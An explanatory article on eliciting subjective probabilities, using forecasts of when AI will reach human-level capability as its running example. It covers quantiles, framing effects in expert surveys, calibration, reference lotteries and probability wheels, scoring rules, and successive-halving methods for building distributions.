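# Eliciting subjective probabilities with lotteries, and how far the answers depend on the wording of the question

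## Subjective probabilities, quantiles and AI milestones

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting a person to state such numbers. Decision analysts have also called it probability encoding, which *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes as "extracting and quantifying individual judgment about uncertain quantities". Elicitation is useful when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can yet measure. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a 2014 workshop, held as part of a project for the UK Department of Health, where five experts judged how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Researchers now ask AI specialists similar questions about when AI milestones will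 be reached. One way to elicit a person's probability for an event is to have them choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning.

### What a date in words leaves out

Suppose an interviewer asks an AI researcher when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the researcher says "probably the late 2030s". That answer is too imprecise for a pensions ministry to plan around, or for someone looking back in 2060 to score.

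Words such as "probably" and "likely" have no agreed numerical meaning. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example that one person might take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), reports that readers gave inconsistent numerical meanings to the terms that the UN's climate panel uses, and that a conversion table reduced the inconsistency only slightly. Some readers even reversed the intended order of the terms.

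"Late 2030s" is also unclear. It could mean a span of years in which the event will happen, or a deadline by which it will have happened. If "probably" means 60% and the researcher meant the span from 2036 to 2039, the chance of the event happening before 2036 is at most 40%. If the researcher meant a deadline at the end of 2039, that chance could be as high as 60%. The difference would matter to a ministry that has to be ready by 2035.

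Analysts of old AI predictions ran into this problem repeatedly. To turn public statements about human-level AI into median dates in *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong had to decide case by case whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. For ranges, Armstrong took the midpoint. The research group AI Impacts later edited the collection and instead used the first year by which each speaker seemed to think AI was more likely than not. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the typical date is 2030 under Armstrong's reading and 2037 under AI Impacts' reading, for largely the same statements. The midpoint rule could also put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

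Researchers may also interpret the event differently, picturing either machines that could do every task or an economy in which they already do. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of AI researchers, tries to prevent this by defining high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the question as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider feasibility and not adoption, to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage, and to assume that science continues without major disruption (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). O'Hagan's workshop method goes further and requires all the experts to agree on a definition before anyone gives a number.

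### The curve behind the answer

With the event fixed, the interviewer can ask for numbers. The table holds a set of answers that our imaginary researcher might give.

| By the end of | Probability that HLMI is feasible by then | Name of the point |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% quantile |
| 2034 | 25% | 25% quantile, or lower quartile |
| 2039 | 50% | 50% quantile, or median |
| 2052 | 75% | 75% quantile, or upper quartile |
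| 2090 | 90% | 90% quantile |

These are five points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has been reached by then. If *T* is the year in which HLMI first becomes feasible, the curve is *F(t)* = P(*T* ≤ *t*). It can rise or stay level over time but cannot fall, since a milestone reached by 2034 has also been reached by 2039.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. Here the 25% quantile is 2034, the year by which the researcher gives the event a 25% chance of happening. The median is the 50% quantile, here 2039. The researcher thinks the event is as likely to happen by the end of that year as to happen later or never. The quartiles are the 25% and 75% quantiles. Together with the median, they divide the future into four periods that the researcher considers equally likely to contain the event.

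Subtraction gives the probability that the event falls in any given span of years. Between the end of 2034 and the end of 2052, it is *F*(2052) − *F*(2034) = 0.75 − 0.25, or 50%. Between the end of 2034 and the end of 2039, it is only 25%. The phrase "probably the late 2030s" described the middle of a wide curve. If it was a claim that the event would probably fall in those years, it is inconsistent with the researcher's own numbers.

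All these numbers describe the researcher's beliefs rather than a property of HLMI. The idea of probability as a personal degree of belief goes back at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, as O'Hagan notes. On this view, two well-informed people can hold different curves without either having made a mistake.

The spread of a forecast matters as much as its median. A colleague with the same median but quartiles of 2037 and 2042 would give HLMI less than a 25% chance by the end of 2036, and would advise the ministry differently about 2034. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) therefore urges people who report ESPAI results to give two points on the curve instead of a single median year. Adamczewski pools the 2023 answers for two descriptions of full automation and summarises them as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

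Some forecasters already publish their beliefs in this form. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. The upper quartile is eleven years after the median, while the lower quartile is only seven years before it. The author attributes part of the probability after 2045 to "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything".

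A curve of this kind need not climb all the way to 100%, because the event may never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute allows for this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and practised forecasters. In spring 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the date if that came about. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert answers: an 80% chance of the event, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065 and a median of 2050 on the condition that it occurs. Someone who held exactly those views would have to multiply. The unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so that person's overall median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and not in 2050. (The figures are medians of separate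 answers, and perhaps no single panellist holds all of them.)

### Two ways to ask for a point

An interviewer can trace the curve by giving a probability and asking for the year (a fixed-probabilities question) or by giving a year and asking for the probability (a fixed-years question). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used both versions for HLMI. Half of the respondents to that question gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The public forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold collected in AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* also come in both forms.

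The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities makes no difference for someone with one settled curve. Our researcher answers 2039 when asked for the year of the 50% chance, and 50% when asked for the probability by 2039. The answer to a fixed-years question is *F(t)*, and the answer to a fixed-probabilities question is given by the inverse of *F*, the year *t* at which *F(t)* equals the given probability. Wherever the curve is rising, each answer determines the other.

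One exception matters for AI. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will never come has a curve that never rises above 80%. That person can answer any fixed-years question, but no year is the right answer to "when will the chance reach 90%?" The ESPAI data may show this difficulty. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 answers, the median respondent put the 90% point for HLMI 50 years away, while the mean was about 457,000 years. A few people must have typed enormous numbers, perhaps because they had no way to enter "never".

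Apart from that exception, the equivalence lets researchers test whether wording affects answers. If they assign the two versions at random, as ESPAI does, the two groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, so their curves should roughly coincide. A difference in answers between two wordings that ask for the same information is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues found one in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Answers to fixed-years questions consistently implied later dates.

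The description of the milestone can also change the answers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that in the latest round, answered in late 2024, the 50% date was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. That gap is a framing effect only if the two descriptions refer to the same event, which is debatable. Asking for a year and asking for a probability do concern the same event, so a gap between those answers is a framing effect.

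### Calibration, and why AI dates teach so little of it

A person is calibrated if the events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so people learn it by making forecasts and checking the outcomes.

Without that practice, they tend to be overconfident. O'Hagan cites studies in which people gave ranges that they were 95% certain contained the true value, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges did. Some of that shortfall may have arisen because the researchers favoured quantities with surprising values, but O'Hagan also doubts that people can judge a 5% chance well.

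A trainer can reveal the answer to a question about river lengths or city populations within a minute, but a forecast of human-level AI can take decades to check. In a 1972 poll described by AI Impacts, 67 AI and computer science experts split roughly equally between expecting machines to reach human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, and later still. The first group couldn't learn that it was wrong until 1992, and the second until 2022, long after many of its members' careers had ended. Even when the date arrives, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. A respondent who had given human-level AI a 30% chance by 1992 would have learned almost nothing when it didn't arrive, because a calibrated person expects seven in ten such forecasts to end that way.

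Forecasters do get feedback on questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecaster can learn from a series of such questions, but it is much less clear that the skill carries over to forecasting the year of HLMI. One established method, which O'Hagan attributes to Roger Cooke, relies on such a transfer. It gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, chosen to resemble the real question as closely as possible. It is hard to say which test questions would closely resemble a question about an event with no precedent.

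Researchers have rarely compared experts' answers with the same experts' earlier ones. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed respondents to an earlier survey again after three years, and could match 49 people across the two surveys. They believed nobody had done this before for forecasts of AI progress.

Because so few outcomes are available, consistency is the most practical check. It is weaker than checking forecasts against outcomes, since a person can be consistent and wrong, but someone who gives two different medians for the same event cannot be right about both. In *FAQ*, a post on the ESPAI's methods, Grace lists inconsistency between wordings among the survey's significant limitations and advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Adamczewski mentions a more radical reading, that expert opinion about these dates is "undefined or unstable".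 A better elicitation method should help if the researchers surveyed have settled probability distributions and report them badly, but if they make up answers when asked, it may only prompt other made-up answers.

A reference lottery is a gamble with a known chance of winning, such as a wheel with a coloured sector. Its usefulness for estimating when AI milestones will occur depends on whether a person's choice between the lottery and a bet on the event reflects only belief, or also how that person feels about money and unknown odds. It also depends on whether the same person would show the same belief if the interviewer worded the question differently.

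## Comparing an event with a lottery to find its probability

### Why a price is a poor guide to belief

One way to find someone's probability for an event is to ask what a bet on it is worth to them. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the obvious interpretation that if you would pay at most £0.80 for the ticket, your degree of belief in rain is 0.8. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on prices of this kind. According to *The subjective theory*, he had written a complete version by April 1928 and was the first to publish, in 1930. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death.

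The price someone puts on a ticket, as a fraction of the prize, equals their probability only if they value a gamble at its average payout, and many people don't. Suppose our imaginary AI researcher gives HLMI a 60% chance of being feasible by the end of 2045, which fits the earlier curve (50% by 2039 and 75% by 2052). A ticket pays $1,000 on the last day of 2045 if HLMI is feasible by then and nothing if it isn't, so its average payout is $600. The price the researcher would accept for the ticket depends on how much extra money matters to them, which economists describe with a utility function *u*. It assigns a number to each sum of money, and the value of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The ticket is therefore worth the sum *c*, payable on the same day, for which *u*(*c*) = 0.6 · *u*($1,000) + 0.4 · *u*($0).

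| Utility of $*x* | Attitude to risk | Worth of the ticket to someone who believes 60% | Belief behind a price of $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | Cautious | $360 | 77% |
| *x* | Neutral | $600 | 60% |
| *x*² | Risk-seeking | $775 | 36% |

Three researchers with these utility functions would name different prices for the same belief, and an interviewer who read the prices as probabilities would record 36%, 60% and 77%. Conversely, a price of $600 could come from any of the three beliefs in the last column, and the interviewer could tell which only by measuring the person's utility function separately.

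Small stakes can make prices a better guide to probabilities, but many people are cautious even over small sums. If the cautious researcher counts the $1,000 as an addition to savings of $50,000, the ticket is worth about $599, almost exactly its average payout. But someone who would sell a $100 ticket on a coin landing heads for $40 may still think heads has a 50% chance.

Ramsey saw the difficulty. He considered betting a sound way to measure belief but an inexact one, because each extra pound matters less than the last and because some people like to bet while others hate it. His remedy was to measure the person's values first. The interviewer looks for an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake and thinks as likely as not. There is a test for this: the person prefers one outcome to another, yet doesn't mind which of them depends on the event happening and which on its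 not happening. Gambles on that event then give a scale of value, *v*, for everything else. Finally the interviewer finds a sure outcome that the person likes exactly as much as a gamble giving the best outcome if the event of interest happens and the worst if it doesn't. The degree of belief in that event is

(*v*(sure) − *v*(worst)) / (*v*(best) − *v*(worst)).

For the cautious researcher this comes to √360 / √1,000, or 0.6, so Ramsey's method recovers the probability that could not be read directly from the price of $360. However, the researcher has to answer a series of questions about money before the first one about HLMI.

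### Staking the same prize on both sides

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage started from a simpler choice. A person chooses which of two events will win them a prize if it happens. The prize is the same for both events, so if they choose the first, they think it is more probable.

Choices like this rank events without giving them numerical probabilities. To get numbers, Savage assumed that the world can be divided into as many equally probable pieces as needed, and worked from a person's preferences among all possible acts. This method is unworkable in an interview. In *ExpEcon Methods*, a 2026 set of lecture slides on economic experiments, Healy objects that learning beliefs in Savage's framework takes "too many questions".

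In "A Definition of Subjective Probability" (1963), Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann made the task easier by using a device with known chances. They distinguished horse lotteries, where the prize depends on an event such as a race, from roulette lotteries, where everyone knows the odds. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains that they combined the two by giving winning bettors a voucher for a roulette bet instead of cash. Anscombe and Aumann assumed that a better voucher on one horse improves the whole bet, and that it doesn't matter whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Together with the usual rules for valuing roulette lotteries, these assumptions give each horse exactly one probability. Bastianello and Vergopoulos return to this definition in *About Subjective Probability* (2023).

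For a single event the idea comes down to one comparison, between a bet on the event and a reference lottery for the same prize. The matching probability is the lottery chance at which the person is indifferent between the two. Write *p* for the person's probability for the event and *q* for the chance of winning the lottery. The two options are worth

- bet on the event: *p* · *u*(prize) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(nothing)
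- reference lottery: *q* · *u*(prize) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(nothing)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(*p* − *q*) · [*u*(prize) − *u*(nothing)].

The square bracket is positive for anyone who would rather have the prize than nothing, so the sign of the expression depends only on how *p* compares with *q*, whatever the person's utility function. The person takes the bet on the event if *p* is larger, takes the lottery if *q* is larger, and is indifferent only when *p* = *q*. All three researchers in the table would choose the bet on HLMI over a lottery with a 55% chance of winning, choose the lottery if its chance were 65%, and be indifferent at 60%.

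Caution about money doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes how someone values sums between the best and worst outcomes, such as the $360 for which the cautious researcher would sell, and here those two outcomes are the only ones possible. A taste or distaste for gambling doesn't affect the comparison either, since both options are gambles.

The prizes have to be equal. Suppose the HLMI ticket paid $1,000 and the lottery only $500. If both researchers were indifferent between the two when the lottery had an 80% chance of winning, the neutral researcher's probability for the event would be 40% and the cautious one's would be 57%, so the interviewer would again need to know each researcher's utility function.

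The result doesn't even require people to weight outcomes by their probabilities. Suppose someone treats a 5% chance as if it were 10%, and distorts other chances in a similar way, so that a chance *p* gets a weight *w*(*p*). Indifference now means *w*(*p*) = *w*(*q*). As long as a higher chance always gets a higher weight, and the same distortion applies to both options, *p* still equals *q*. *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992) develops this separation of belief from attitude to risk in general form. The classical derivations relied on the independence axiom, which holds that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which of them a person prefers. People often violate this axiom, so a definition that doesn't need it applies to more people.

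### Finding the matching probability with a wheel

The decision analysts at Stanford Research Institute, where Spetzler and Staël von Holstein developed their interview methods, used a probability wheel as the reference lottery. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, describe a disk with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer can change the size of the orange sector. The chance that the pointer is over orange when the disk stops spinning equals the orange sector's share of the disk.

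The interviewer first defines the event, and the definition should be clear enough that a clairvoyant could say whether the event happened without asking for clarification. The interviewer then sets the prize, which must be identical for both bets, including the date of payment. If the wheel paid $1,000 today and the HLMI ticket paid in 2045, an impatient researcher would favour the wheel whatever they believed about HLMI.

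The interviewer then sets the wheel and asks which bet the person would rather hold. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise starting with an orange sector that is obviously too small, then one that is obviously too large. These two choices reveal little, but they get the person used to the task. The interviewer then adjusts the sector's size until the person can't choose between the bets.

The quickest systematic way to do this is to halve the remaining range each time. For a researcher who believes the event is 60% likely, it goes as follows.

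| Choice | Orange on the wheel | The researcher prefers | The probability lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | the bet on HLMI | 50% and 100% |
| 2 | 75% | the wheel | 50% and 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | the wheel | 50% and 62.5% |
| 4 | 56.3% | the bet on HLMI | 56.3% and 62.5% |
| 5 | 59.4% | the bet on HLMI | 59.4% and 62.5% |
| 6 | 60.9% | the wheel | 59.4% and 60.9% |

After *n* choices the remaining range is 1/2ⁿ wide, and its midpoint is off by at most half that width. Four choices are enough to come within 5 percentage points of the person's probability, six within 1 point, and nine within 0.1 point. Healy also lists the option of showing all the comparisons at once and asking where the person switches from one bet to the other. That list of comparisons would need 49 rows to come within 1 point.

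Halving is fast, but it doesn't correct mistakes. If the researcher mistakenly takes the HLMI bet against a 75% wheel at the second choice, every later setting will be above 75%. The researcher will then choose the wheel four times running, and the search will end between 75% and 76.6%. A long run of identical answers may mean that an earlier answer was wrong, which offering the doubtful comparison again can fix. More questions also can't make the answer more precise than the person's belief. Somebody who finds every wheel between 55% and 65% equally hard to choose against the event doesn't have a probability that is exact to a tenth of a point.

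Staël von Holstein and Matheson consider the wheel most useful for probabilities between 10% and 90%, because people find it hard to tell very small sectors apart. They mention an urn of 1,000 coloured balls as a substitute, though they think people find the wheel easier to picture. For rare events, they suggest comparisons such as tossing ten heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

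Their manual includes a long sample interview, closely modelled on a real one but with the details disguised. Ed Smallcastle, from a company's marketing department, is judging the yearly sales of a new machine. The interviewer asks him to choose between winning a hypothetical $1,000 if sales exceed 1,000 units and winning the same sum if the wheel stops on orange. When 20% of the wheel is orange, Smallcastle bets on sales. At 80% he chooses the wheel, and at 35% he hesitates but stays with sales. At 45% he would flip a coin to decide, so his matching probability for sales above 1,000 units is 45%.

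The example also shows how easily an interviewer can go wrong. If Smallcastle gives sales above 1,000 a 45% chance, then sales of 1,000 or less have a 55% chance, but the manual plots 45% for the lower range. When the interviewer later offers the same bet again, Smallcastle prefers the wheel at 60% orange but says he is indifferent at 65%, where the wheel should look even better. This inconsistency may only be a slip in writing up the interview, but with a real person, the interviewer would have to ask again.

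### What the inference assumes

The step from a choice to a belief rests on four premises:

1. The person prefers the better chance at the same prize.
2. The prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event occurs.
3. The person takes the stated chance of the lottery at face value.
4. The person treats known and unknown chances alike.

If all four premises hold and the person is indifferent when the lottery's chance is *q*, then the person's probability for the event is *q*. This follows algebraically, but the premises are claims about how people behave, and they can be false. In *Psychological Probabilities*, early lecture notes on choosing among lottery tickets, Savage wrote that the theory "must stand or fall on its experimental test" and that its psychological assumptions were naive enough that one should expect it to fail in many contexts.

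The premise that people go for the better chance assumes that they choose bets only to win. Smallcastle wanted his company to approve the new machine, and when offered a bet on sales *below* 800 units, he replied, "I don't like to bet on that kind of thing". The interviewer asked him to imagine that he had moved to a different part of the company and was only watching. Smallcastle then chose the wheel when it was 45% orange and again at 25%, and was indifferent at 20%. The premise also fails if the prize is too small to care about, because *u*(prize) − *u*(nothing) is then close to zero and boredom or loyalty can decide the choice.

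Because the prize must keep its value, the method doesn't work for people to whom $1,000 would matter more in one future than in the other. An AI researcher, for example, might well expect money to matter less once machines can do every task. Ramsey used a related condition when he started with a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake, which he called "ethically neutral". Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* reconstructs Ramsey's method without that notion.

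Someone who takes the lottery at face value doesn't suspect the interviewer of weighting the wheel and doesn't misjudge the size of a sector. Even experts can get a "known" chance wrong. Staël von Holstein and Matheson offer a royal flush in poker as a reference event with a chance of roughly 1 in 65,000. In a five-card deal, that is the chance of any straight flush, and the chance of a royal flush is 1 in 649,740. An interviewer who used their figure would overstate the probability of a rare event tenfold and couldn't detect the error from the person's choices.

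The last premise connects a bet on a unique event to a spin of a wheel. It rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones, which would pull the matching probability below the person's real belief. It also rules out the opposite preference, which would push the matching probability above that belief. Smallcastle explained his first choice partly by saying "I don't like the wheel", and if he meant it, his 45% was too high. Savage's axioms allow neither preference. Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat every uncertainty like ordinary probability, with no distinction between the chance that Donald Trump wins re-election and the chance that a fair coin lands heads.

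### Direct estimates, betting odds and scoring rules

An interviewer can also skip the lottery and ask for the probability directly. Direct estimation needs no prize, so it doesn't matter what money will be worth in 2045 or how the person feels about unknown odds. But the person has to turn a feeling of confidence into a percentage, while with the wheel they only have to judge which of two chances is greater. Staël von Holstein and Matheson begin with the wheel because, in their experience, most people find direct answers difficult, and many who prefer to give them turn out to have little confidence in their first numbers. They move to direct questions if they expect the two methods to give similar answers. Their approach is based on their judgement as practised interviewers, not on a controlled comparison.

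In the sample interview, Smallcastle first puts the chance of sales above 3,000 units at one in ten. Later, using the wheel, he gives only about 5% to sales above 2,500, which must be at least as likely as sales above 3,000. The interviewer trusts the later answer, because answers to early questions asked without the wheel often overstate the chance of extreme results.

Betting odds have the same problem as prices. Someone who will risk up to $60 to gain $40 on HLMI by 2045 is betting at odds of 3 to 2, which imply a probability of 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. But the person could lose $60, gain $40, or decline the bet and keep what they have. With three possible outcomes, the utility function no longer cancels, and a cautious person will demand better odds than their belief warrants. A reference lottery involves no stake, as Smallcastle noticed ("Can't lose either way") as soon as the interviewer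 explained the game.

A scoring rule pays people according to the probability they state and the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, someone who states a probability *r* receives 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if the event occurs and 1 − *r*² dollars if it doesn't. A researcher who believes the probability is 60% earns an average of 76 cents by stating 60%, 75 cents by stating 50% and 72 cents by stating 80%, so stating the honest probability earns the most on average. Savage's paper on eliciting probabilities, published in December 1971, a month after his death, was largely about rules of this kind. Sono (2006) notes in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary in Japanese, that nine of the ten sections of Savage's paper are mathematical.

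The quadratic rule rewards honesty only if the person cares about the average payment. Stating 50% brings 75 cents whatever happens, so a cautious researcher may move their answer towards 50% to reduce the risk. The binarized scoring rule, one of the newer rules on Healy's list, avoids this by varying the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money. The only outcomes are winning the prize or not, so utility cancels as it does with the wheel.

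## Building a whole distribution, one quantile at a time

A single wheel comparison gives a person's probability for one event, such as HLMI by the end of 2045. To trace the whole distribution, the interviewer can repeat the comparison for other years. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend five to ten points, taken in no obvious order. They also tell the interviewer to keep the plot out of sight, because people who see it may adjust their answers to fit a smooth curve. Alternatively, the interviewer can look for the years that divide the future into equally likely periods, which gives the median and quartiles directly and doesn't need a wheel.

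### Starting with the extremes

People who begin with a best guess and then judge how far off it might be tend to stay too close to that first number, a habit psychologists call anchoring. Staël von Holstein and Matheson cite experiments in which people who gave their median first then put the quartiles too close to it.

A number in the question can have the same effect. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on training courses for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had described themselves as Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average.

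Many interviewers start at the ends of the range. In SHELF, the protocol that O'Hagan used in the 2014 workshop on long-term illness, each expert writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator then asks the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside that range. An expert who would believe the report needs a wider range.

The interviewers at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) asked people to imagine that an extreme outcome had already happened and to explain how it came about. This can reveal unstated assumptions. Smallcastle, the marketing man in the sample interview, first gave 2,000 units as a really high figure for sales. When the interviewer asked what could push sales higher, Smallcastle realized he had counted only customers in accounting. He raised the figure to 3,000 to include other customers.

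An interviewer could ask an AI researcher to explain how HLMI became feasible by the end of 2028, and then why it was still not feasible in 2100. If both stories come easily, the researcher's curve should probably be wide.

### Halving the range

In successive halving, the respondent starts with the full range and chooses which part is more likely to contain the answer. *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations* (Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann, 2025) gives an example with next year's inflation. A respondent thinks there is almost no chance of inflation below 0% or above 20%. The first question divides the range at 10%, and the respondent thinks the higher part is more likely. The next divides it at 15%, and the lower part seems more likely. At 12.5% the lower part still seems more likely, so the median lies between 10% and 12.5% and is recorded as 11.25%.

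The same procedure then divides the range below 11.25% to find the lower quartile, and the range above it to find the upper quartile. The respondent never has to state a probability. The method also works without outer limits, but Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues include them because they help people organise their thoughts.

The interviewer can turn each question into a pair of bets. One pays $1,000 if HLMI is feasible by the end of 2039, and the other pays $1,000 if it isn't. If the researcher would happily swap either bet for the other, the two events are exchangeable, so the researcher considers them equally likely. Baillon (2008) based an elicitation method on this idea in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*. The two events also cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 1 and each must be 1/2. The utility function cancels because, as with the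 wheel, the prize is the same on both sides.

Unlike the wheel, exchangeable events don't require anyone to compare HLMI with a device whose odds are known. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will usually dislike them equally on both sides of 2039. Baillon's experiment found no sign that people preferred some bets because of what they knew about the process behind them. But it suggested that people's probabilities may not be additive, meaning the chances they give to two parts of a range may not add up to the chance they give the whole.

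O'Hagan saw something similar in a small exercise on how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. People who had a single category for "less than 60" gave it 7.7% on average, while those who had it split into two categories gave them 10.4% in total. If a researcher judges dates in this way, two quarters found by halving may not add up to the half they came from.

An interviewer can also divide the range into thirds. Staël von Holstein and Matheson have the person rank three periods by likelihood, then shorten the most likely and lengthen the least likely until all three seem equally likely. In an online tool hosted by the University of Nottingham, experts drag two dividers until the three coloured sections of a bar are equally likely to contain the answer. For the researcher with a median of 2039, the dividers would be at about 2036 and 2048, if the curve is straight between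 its quartiles and the median. With thirds, nobody has to name a central year first, so no such year can act as an anchor.

### How an early mistake carries over

In successive halving, each question starts from the last answer, so errors carry forward. Suppose the researcher carelessly accepts 2042 as the median instead of 2039. On the earlier curve, the probability of HLMI by 2042 is about 56%. Halving the probability on each side of 2042 then gives the 28% and 78% points instead of the 25% and 75% points. Each quartile is off by half of the error in the median, even if the researcher makes no further mistake.

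The error is proportionally larger in the tails. If the researcher splits the earliest period into two equally likely parts ten times in a row, the event should have about a 0.1% chance of happening before the final date. But if the earlier part holds 55% of the probability each time instead of 50%, that chance is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, which is about two and a half times what it should be. Staël von Holstein and Matheson therefore advise against continuing past the quartiles.

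In *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity* (2017), Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid the chain by fixing 0°C in advance as a dividing point. They asked 82 students about the temperature in Rotterdam and New York on a coming January afternoon. They used separate questions to find the median, to split the temperatures below 0°C into two equally likely parts, and to do the same for those above 0°C. For Rotterdam, the last two splits fell on average at −3.65°C and 4.91°C.

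The range between two such points holds half of the probability, because it contains half of the probability below zero and half of the probability above it. For HLMI, an interviewer could fix the year 2045, when our researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI will have arrived. Halving the 60% before 2045 gives the 30% point, and halving the 40% after it gives the 80% point, which leaves 50% between them. A mistake about the median can't affect either answer. But the two points aren't the quartiles, so the interviewer has to fit a curve to find those. Abdellaoui and colleagues assumed a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves.

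A chain can also give people a reason to answer strategically when real money is at stake. Someone who expects the next bets to be about the period before the median can name a median later than the one they believe. This lengthens the period, so every bet on a part of it is more likely to win.

Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw (2011), in *Do Monetary Incentives and Chained Questions Affect the Validity of Risk Estimates*, tested chained questions on 80 people recruited outside supermarkets in Trento, Italy. The questions were about apples in 2030, including how many would contain pesticide residues. Some people answered the median and quartile questions for one quantity before starting the next, so they could see that the questions were chained. Others answered questions about the three quantities in mixed order. An answer counted as valid if the person later put the same cash value on bets on the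 two parts that the answer implied were equally likely.

| | Chain visible | Chain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real prize | 26% valid | 39% valid |
| Hypothetical prize | 22% valid | 30% valid |

Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw (2012), in *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, attribute the better answers to people not noticing the chain. But each group had only 16 to 23 members, and mixing the order doesn't remove the chain, because each quartile question still started from the person's own median. The experiment is therefore more relevant to strategy and confusion than to inherited errors. Most answers failed even in the best group, although people chose their cash values from only six sums, which should have made it easy to give the same value twice.

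### A lottery check worked in full

A lottery check tests a stated quantile by offering a choice between a bet on it and a reference lottery with the same nominal chance of winning. For example, a second imaginary expert names 2036 as the median for HLMI. The interviewer sets the wheel to 50% orange and asks the expert to choose between winning $1,000 if HLMI is feasible by the end of 2036 and winning $1,000 if the wheel stops on orange. Both bets would pay out on the same day.

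The expert chooses the wheel, and so considers HLMI less than 50% likely by the end of 2036. The year in which the chance reaches 50% must therefore be later. The interviewer moves the date later each time the expert chooses the wheel, and earlier each time the expert chooses the bet. The interviewer next tries 2040, then the year halfway between 2036 and 2040, and afterwards repeats the search with a 25% wheel and a 75% wheel.

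| Orange on the wheel | Bet on HLMI by the end of | The expert prefers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2036 | the wheel | The median is later than 2036 |
| 50% | 2040 | the bet | The median is earlier than 2040 |
| 50% | 2038 | neither | The median is 2038 |
| 25% | 2029 | the wheel | The lower quartile is later than 2029 |
| 25% | 2033 | the bet | The lower quartile is earlier than 2033 |
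| 25% | 2031 | neither | The lower quartile is 2031 |
| 75% | 2050 | the wheel | The upper quartile is later than 2050 |
| 75% | 2060 | the bet | The upper quartile is earlier than 2060 |
| 75% | 2055 | neither | The upper quartile is 2055 |

The check moved the median by two years. It also produced two quartiles that don't depend on the median, because each search compares dates with a wheel rather than with an earlier answer. Anchoring can still link the answers, because an expert who has said "2036" aloud may stay too close to that date throughout.

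The years are more exact where the curve rises more steeply. It rises by about 3.6 percentage points a year between 2031 and 2038, and by about 1.5 a year between 2038 and 2055. An expert who can't distinguish chances that are two points apart will be indifferent across a range of about half a year in the first period and more than a year in the second.

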